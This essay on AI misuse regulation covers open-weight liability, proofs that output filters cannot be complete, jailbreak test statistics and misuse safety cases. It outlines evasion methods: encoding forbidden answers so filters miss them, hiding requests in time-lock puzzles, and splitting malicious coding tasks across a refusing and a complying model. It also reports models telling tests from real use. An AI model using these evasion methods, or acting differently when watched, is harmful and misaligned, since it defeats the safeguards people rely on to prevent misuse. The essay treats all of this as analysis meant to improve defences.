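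The best reply is that nobody has written the standards yet. A regulator could approve any model that stays below a set level of danger after someone has altered it, and gpt-oss might have passed such a test. The bill is also aimed at the most capable models, so many smaller open ones should fall outside it. The sponsors are still taking comments and could write both points into the bill. They could also limit liability for altered copies to foreseeable harm within a fixed period, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does with a five-year limit. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, which generally means protection from liability for those who meet stated conditions.

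The objection is therefore sound if the standards require developers to control a model after release, but much weaker if they are based on what an altered copy can do. Some models would fail even the second kind of standard. The law is meant to keep developers from publishing the weights of a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon once its safeguards are removed.

### Models published in another country

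A US law that stopped American companies from publishing weights would leave most of the best open-weight models available. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

A country can still regulate what happens on its territory. It can forbid its cloud companies and websites from offering a particular foreign model, keep the model out of government offices, and fine a foreign developer that has customers or assets there, as the EU can under its AI Act. These measures would work on businesses, which have something to lose, but would hardly affect a terrorist, who needs to download the file only once.

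Banning the download itself would be far harder. Masnick describes talk in Washington in July of restricting Chinese models, based on the arguments politicians had used against TikTok. But unlike TikTok, which is a service with an operator, a model is a file that anyone can copy. American export rules wouldn't help, because they control what leaves the country and generally exempt technology that is freely available. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could carry out a ban on open weights.

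The country where the developer works has much more power, because it can act before publication. In mid-October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. A general-purpose model that can find software flaws may or may not count as such a tool. If it does, Chinese officials could decide whether the next Kimi model may be exported.

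Hedlin proposes that the United States make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. Such models could win over hospitals and companies that care about safety, but a terrorist would still choose whichever model refuses least. An agreement between the United States and China to test the most capable models before publication would do more to address that problem. It would cover most of the leading open-weight developers, because so few companies can afford to train such models.

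## Whether anyone can show that a system cannot be misused

A developer that calls its chatbot safe from terrorists and criminals could mean any of three things:

- Misuse is impossible.
- Misuse is unlikely unless the attacker puts in more than a stated amount of effort.
- Some misuse will happen, but the remaining risk is acceptable.

Nobody can show that a general-purpose chatbot is impossible to misuse, and several theorems help explain why. Testers can show how much effort a system withstood, as long as they say who tried to break its safeguards and how. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on figures nobody has measured, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Evidence of how much effort a system withstood is therefore the most suitable thing for a law to require.

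### Why no filter can catch every harmful answer

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that a filter can't be complete if it judges answers by their meaning, such as whether they explain how to commit a crime.

Chatbots write programs, so a filter that caught every harmful one would have to predict what any program will do when it runs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no method can get this right for every possible program. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to chatbots, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, because real computers have limited memory and chatbots write answers of limited length. In practice, though, antivirus companies have struggled with the same problem for decades.

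Their other argument does cover answers of limited length. Suppose the user and the model share a code that the filter doesn't know. The model writes a forbidden answer in that code, the filter sees only the coded text, and the user decodes it. For any forbidden text and any innocent text, some code turns the first into the second. A filter that had to allow for every possible code could therefore only block everything or nothing, because any answer might be a forbidden one in disguise.

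The proof assumes that the model can apply the code accurately, and it allows codes that would be useless in practice. For example, a code that turns a nerve-agent recipe into a weather report doesn't help someone who doesn't have the recipe, because he would need it to write the code. He needs a code that works on answers he hasn't seen, and such codes often produce strange-looking text. A filter can block text it can't decode, but this would also block some legitimate work with encoded data.

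The proof also covers only filters that see the answer without the question. Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't apply to filters that read the two together, and they did not study filters that use the model's internal signals. Anthropic's latest published classifiers read the question and answer together and also use the model's internal signals.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out more precisely when a filter can block every forbidden answer and pass every permitted one. If a model can produce any text, such a filter can exist only if some procedure can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. A list of banned phrases meets this condition. Any filter that enforces a ban on programs that do harm when they run will make infinitely many mistakes, because no procedure can always identify those programs.

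Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare, just as square numbers are infinite in number but make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. If answers have a maximum length, as they do in practice, a perfect filter exists in principle, though no general method can build one for every maximum length.

Other researchers have derived limits with different methods. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI, and *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit for one class of defences that wrap around a model. *The Defense Trilemma* also cautions against concluding that defence is futile. That seems right, because all these theorems rule out perfection but do not establish how often a good filter fails.

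### Requests that a cheaper filter can't recognise

Developers want filters that use much less computing power than the model itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can recognise every harmful request.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can make quickly but which takes a set amount of computing to solve. One version starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, dividing by *n* each time and keeping only the remainder. The solution is:

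*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Someone who knows which two prime numbers multiply to make *n* can take a shortcut. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60 and keep the remainder, 4. Then 2⁴ gives 16 at once. A real puzzle uses enormous numbers, and cryptographers know of no other way to speed up the squarings, even with many computers.

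In the proof, the puzzle's solution is the key that decrypts a hidden harmful request. The attacker uses the shortcut to make the puzzle, and the model has enough time to solve it by doing the squarings. A filter that has to run much faster than the model doesn't have enough time to solve it, so it can't distinguish this request from a harmless one.

This requires a model that solves the puzzle and obeys whatever it finds inside. Ball and colleagues constructed such a model for their proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof shows that such models can exist, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. They reply that weaknesses that seemed contrived have been exploited before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed only theoretical.

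Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that screen a model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof involves a malicious model and a kind of harm that no efficient filter can detect in the text. The result is less relevant to cases like a criminal seeking a bomb recipe, because an expert can usually recognise one on sight.

Both results cover only filters outside the model. A probe avoids the problem of speed because it uses the model's own calculations, but probes can fail too. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a defence that steers a model by its internal signals, and says that this defence gives no worst-case guarantee. The developer can train the defence on only a finite number of examples, and an internal state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text.

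Experiments also suggest that more filtering reduces harmful answers but doesn't eliminate them. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, gave filters more and more chances to check a model's output. The rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model they tried. But the researchers identified harmful answers largely by keywords, so some of the answers still counted as harmful may have been harmless text that contained alarming words.

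### Harmless answers that add up to harm

Even a model that refused every harmful request could help a criminal. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with 300 tasks, each of which required working software with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, refused to write such code. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, complied but rarely succeeded. When the researchers had Claude do the legitimate programming, which no filter should have blocked, and had Llama add the hole, they succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 3% at most for either model alone.

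The gain was smaller with some other models. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. The researchers also used AI to write the tasks and grade the results. All the models are now very old. Current open-weight models can do much more of the difficult work themselves, so a criminal has less need to combine them with a closed model.

The experiment shows that testers who examine one model at a time can miss real misuse, but not that anyone could make a biological weapon this way. Glukhov and colleagues, who described a similar problem for a single model, point out that the user has to know how the pieces fit together. A programmer often knows this, but a novice who wants to make a biological virus usually doesn't, and working out the plan may be the hardest part.

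*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that testers should measure what an attacker could work out from a model's answers, not just whether each answer is dangerous. It adds that proper defences will make the model less useful to honest users. A company that monitors accounts can connect the requests one customer makes to it, but not requests spread across several companies. A developer could fully obey a law against "harmful output" and still fail to prevent misuse that combines individually harmless answers.

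Some narrower systems allow a guarantee. If a bank's chatbot accepts only 500 approved questions and gives one fixed answer to each, staff can read every answer and confirm that none explains how to make a bomb. Amer and colleagues also prove that software can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, provided it can check every action in advance and block it. A laboratory could use this method to keep an AI agent from ordering DNA without a person's approval. The method doesn't work for advice, because the person who reads it carries out the harmful action where the software can't block it.

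### What a test without failures shows

If misuse is possible, a developer can still try to show that it is difficult. Suppose testers pick 1,000 attacks at random from a large set and none works. If a share *p* of the whole set worked, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of the attacks in the set work. This means that if the share were higher, testers repeating this procedure would find at least one working attack at least 95% of the time.

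Timm and colleagues drew their 1,000 random attacks from more than 100 million valid combinations. Applied to 100 million combinations, the 0.3% limit means that a model with no failures in the test could still have up to 300,000 working jailbreaks. To rule out even one with the same confidence, the testers would have to try 95 million combinations. At the roughly $3.70 per attack that FAR.AI spent on Grok 4.5, this would cost about $350 million.

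The calculation assumes uniform sampling, in which every combination has the same chance of selection. Timm and colleagues came close to this by spreading the attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies, with about 43 attacks each, and choosing the other components at random. For any one strategy, 43 failed attacks only lower the upper limit on the success rate to 6.7%. A model could therefore be quite weak against one strategy and still pass the test.

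The result also depends on the software that grades the answers. In biology, FAR.AI's grader missed a third of the real successes. If it missed all kinds of successful answers at that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, which is below the 75% that FAR.AI required. The grader probably misses fewer of the most detailed answers, since ten jailbreaks passed in biology on an older Grok model. Still, finding no jailbreaks that pass is less reassuring when the grader misses this many successes.

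The limit is weaker still because attackers don't choose their attempts at random. On Grok 4.5, the expert's attacks succeeded about 12 times as often as the random ones. If attackers also adapt to each refusal, their attempts are no longer independent draws from a fixed set, and the formula no longer applies.

If one request in a million gets a harmful answer, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, but a service that handles a billion requests will give about 1,000 such answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to extrapolate from small tests to services with many users. The method works best if future requests resemble past ones. That is a reasonable assumption about ordinary customers, but attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

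A sound claim about effort therefore describes what happened in a particular test. For example, a developer might say that 20 experienced testers spent 1,000 hours on this version of the model, without having their accounts banned, and got usable answers to no more than three of ten questions. The result doesn't cover cleverer attackers or later versions of the model, but another team can repeat the test, and a regulator can check whether the developer described it honestly. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules similarly set a tolerated error rate for a stated use and attacker, instead of banning certain answers outright.

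### How a safety case turns effort into risk

A regulator who knows that a jailbreak takes 40 hours still can't tell how many attacks to expect. In a safety case, a developer tries to connect the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse, both meant to show that the risk is "tolerably low". The developer can argue either that the model isn't capable enough to help with the attack or that safeguards keep people from using the help it could give.

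Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument about safeguards for an imaginary developer. It has five main steps:

1. The developer sets a limit on expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year, and describes the attacker it has in mind. Clymer and colleagues choose a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.
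2. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what this attacker would ask. Paid testers try to get answers, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained as the hours pass.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. The developer adds this time whenever the main testers would have lost theirs.
4. The developer uses the total effort to estimate how many more attacks would succeed than if the model didn't exist.
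5. Testing continues after release. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

The fourth step uses the following formula:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds. The integral averages that chance over all attackers. The developer calculates the risk with and without the protected model, and the difference is the uplift.

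Safeguards reduce the risk by making an attack take longer. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, it takes 80. If 40% of attackers would work on a plot for 20 days but only 10% would keep going for 80, the safeguards deter three-quarters of those who would otherwise have got all the answers.

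Clymer and colleagues also simulated the effect of someone suddenly publishing a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the simulation's inputs. A month is too slow if an attacker can do serious damage within days, and they leave such cases to future work.

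The finished safety case organizes all this into claims supported by evidence. The main claim is that the model doesn't raise the risk above the limit. It depends on three other claims: that the model could exceed the limit only by helping novices in the way the developer studied, that the safeguards and response plan keep this risk low enough, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

### An example with 200 would-be attackers

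A much simpler calculation shows how far the result depends on guesses. Suppose 200 people a year try to carry out a certain kind of attack, and 10% of them get past a chatbot's safeguards. The chatbot's help raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, and the others are no better or worse off than before. The number of extra attacks per year is:

200 × 0.10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.4

That is one extra attack every two and a half years, on top of the two a year that would have succeeded anyway. Without safeguards, there would be four extra attacks a year.

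| Input | Value | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 200 | A guess, because police know only about the plots they discover |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 10% | Partly measured by red-teaming, though testers aren't terrorists |
| Chance of success without the chatbot | 1% | A guess based on a small number of past attempts |
| Chance of success with its help | 3% | Mostly a guess, because trials measure separate tasks and not whole attacks |

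The answer varies widely within the plausible range of these guesses. With 50 attackers, 5% getting past the safeguards and a gain of one percentage point, there would be one extra attack in 40 years. With 800 attackers, 20% getting past and a gain of four points, there would be more than six a year.

Better trials would help, but only if they are large. In this example, the confidence interval from the trial by Hong and colleagues corresponds to anything from 0.15 fewer attacks a year to 0.32 more, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot adds to the danger.

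The calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards. If one filter lets 5% of attackers through and another lets 10% through, the first allows half as many extra attacks, whether there are 50 attackers or 800. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that one filter is twice as good as another for this purpose without knowing how many attacks either would prevent.

A count of attacks also ignores how bad they are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on misuse should be based on expected harm, and that developers should separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. If each attack in the example killed five people, the chatbot would add two expected deaths a year. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people would add 100. A one-in-a-million chance would add one, and nobody has a good way to tell which probability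 is closer to the truth.

Even exact figures wouldn't settle whether two extra deaths a year is acceptable. The answer depends partly on what else the model does, such as how many lives it saves by speeding up medical research. A legislature or regulator is better placed to decide this than the company that sells the model.

### Objections to safety cases

Clymer and colleagues call their risk estimate a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally more helpful than no model. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, including that each attempt is independent of the others, since real attackers share jailbreaks. They suggest correcting for such problems with cautious estimates, but warn that if the estimates are too cautious, the developer will keep raising false alarms.

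Several important claims in the example are supported only by "expert assessment", including the claims that the test requests are representative and that the inputs to the risk estimate are cautious enough. The argument also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does with real users. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues noted that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer would now need stronger evidence that a model behaves the same way in both.

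A safety case about lone novices would not cover some of the people this kind of law is meant to stop, such as Boko Haram's AI units. Clymer and colleagues add that their method is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. This is true of many ordinary shootings and bombings, where the attacker may want only a short conversation about targets and timing.

Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name but not enough of the method (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In other industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the product goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their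 development, not because test planes didn't crash.

This criticism applies to the example by Clymer and colleagues, which assumes the model is dangerous and assesses whether safeguards can contain it. A fuller case would also explain why the developer left material about biological weapons in the training data, if it did.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies should write safety cases at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort people's judgement, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The concern is reasonable, since a company that has to argue for its own product has a motive to overlook evidence against it. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", where the document only serves to approve a decision managers have already made.

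Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the objection only if the developer is willing to stop when the evidence is bad. A regulator could make this more likely by having its own experts look for flaws in the safety case. AI researchers have similarly suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases. But these were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weaker evidence against using both.

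Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing safety case. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading of British defence practice, which requires checks until the equipment goes out of service. The objection also doesn't fit the example by Clymer and colleagues, in which testers keep working for as long as the model is on sale.

### Which claim a statute could demand

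A law that required developers to make misuse impossible would effectively ban general-purpose chatbots. If officials didn't enforce it literally, it would encourage companies to promise what they can't deliver. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that claimed nobody could misuse its model might be making an illegal false statement about catastrophic risk. A legislature could reasonably demand a guarantee only for narrow, specified actions, such as an AI agent sending an order to a DNA supplier.

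A statute could require a developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it shouldn't require the developer to achieve an exact level of risk, because compliance would be hard to check. If the law allowed no more than 0.4 extra attacks a year on average, a model exactly at that limit would have about a 67% chance of causing no extra attacks in one year and a 14% chance of causing none in five. Even after an attack, investigators often couldn't tell whether it would have happened without the model. The law could instead require the developer to write a safety case, giving a range for every input and stating which inputs it measured. The regulator would set the limit and could reject a weak argument.

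The claim about effort is the one a statute could sensibly make a condition of release. The regulator would choose the testers, how many hours they get and a secret set of requests, and the developer could not release the model if the testers got too many usable answers. The required effort could be higher for biological weapons than for scams. Because attackers improve, the developer would have to pass the test again regularly and after major changes to the model.

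Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to consider a restriction's possible drawbacks as well as the assurance it provides. For a test of effort, that means also limiting how many legitimate requests the model may refuse.
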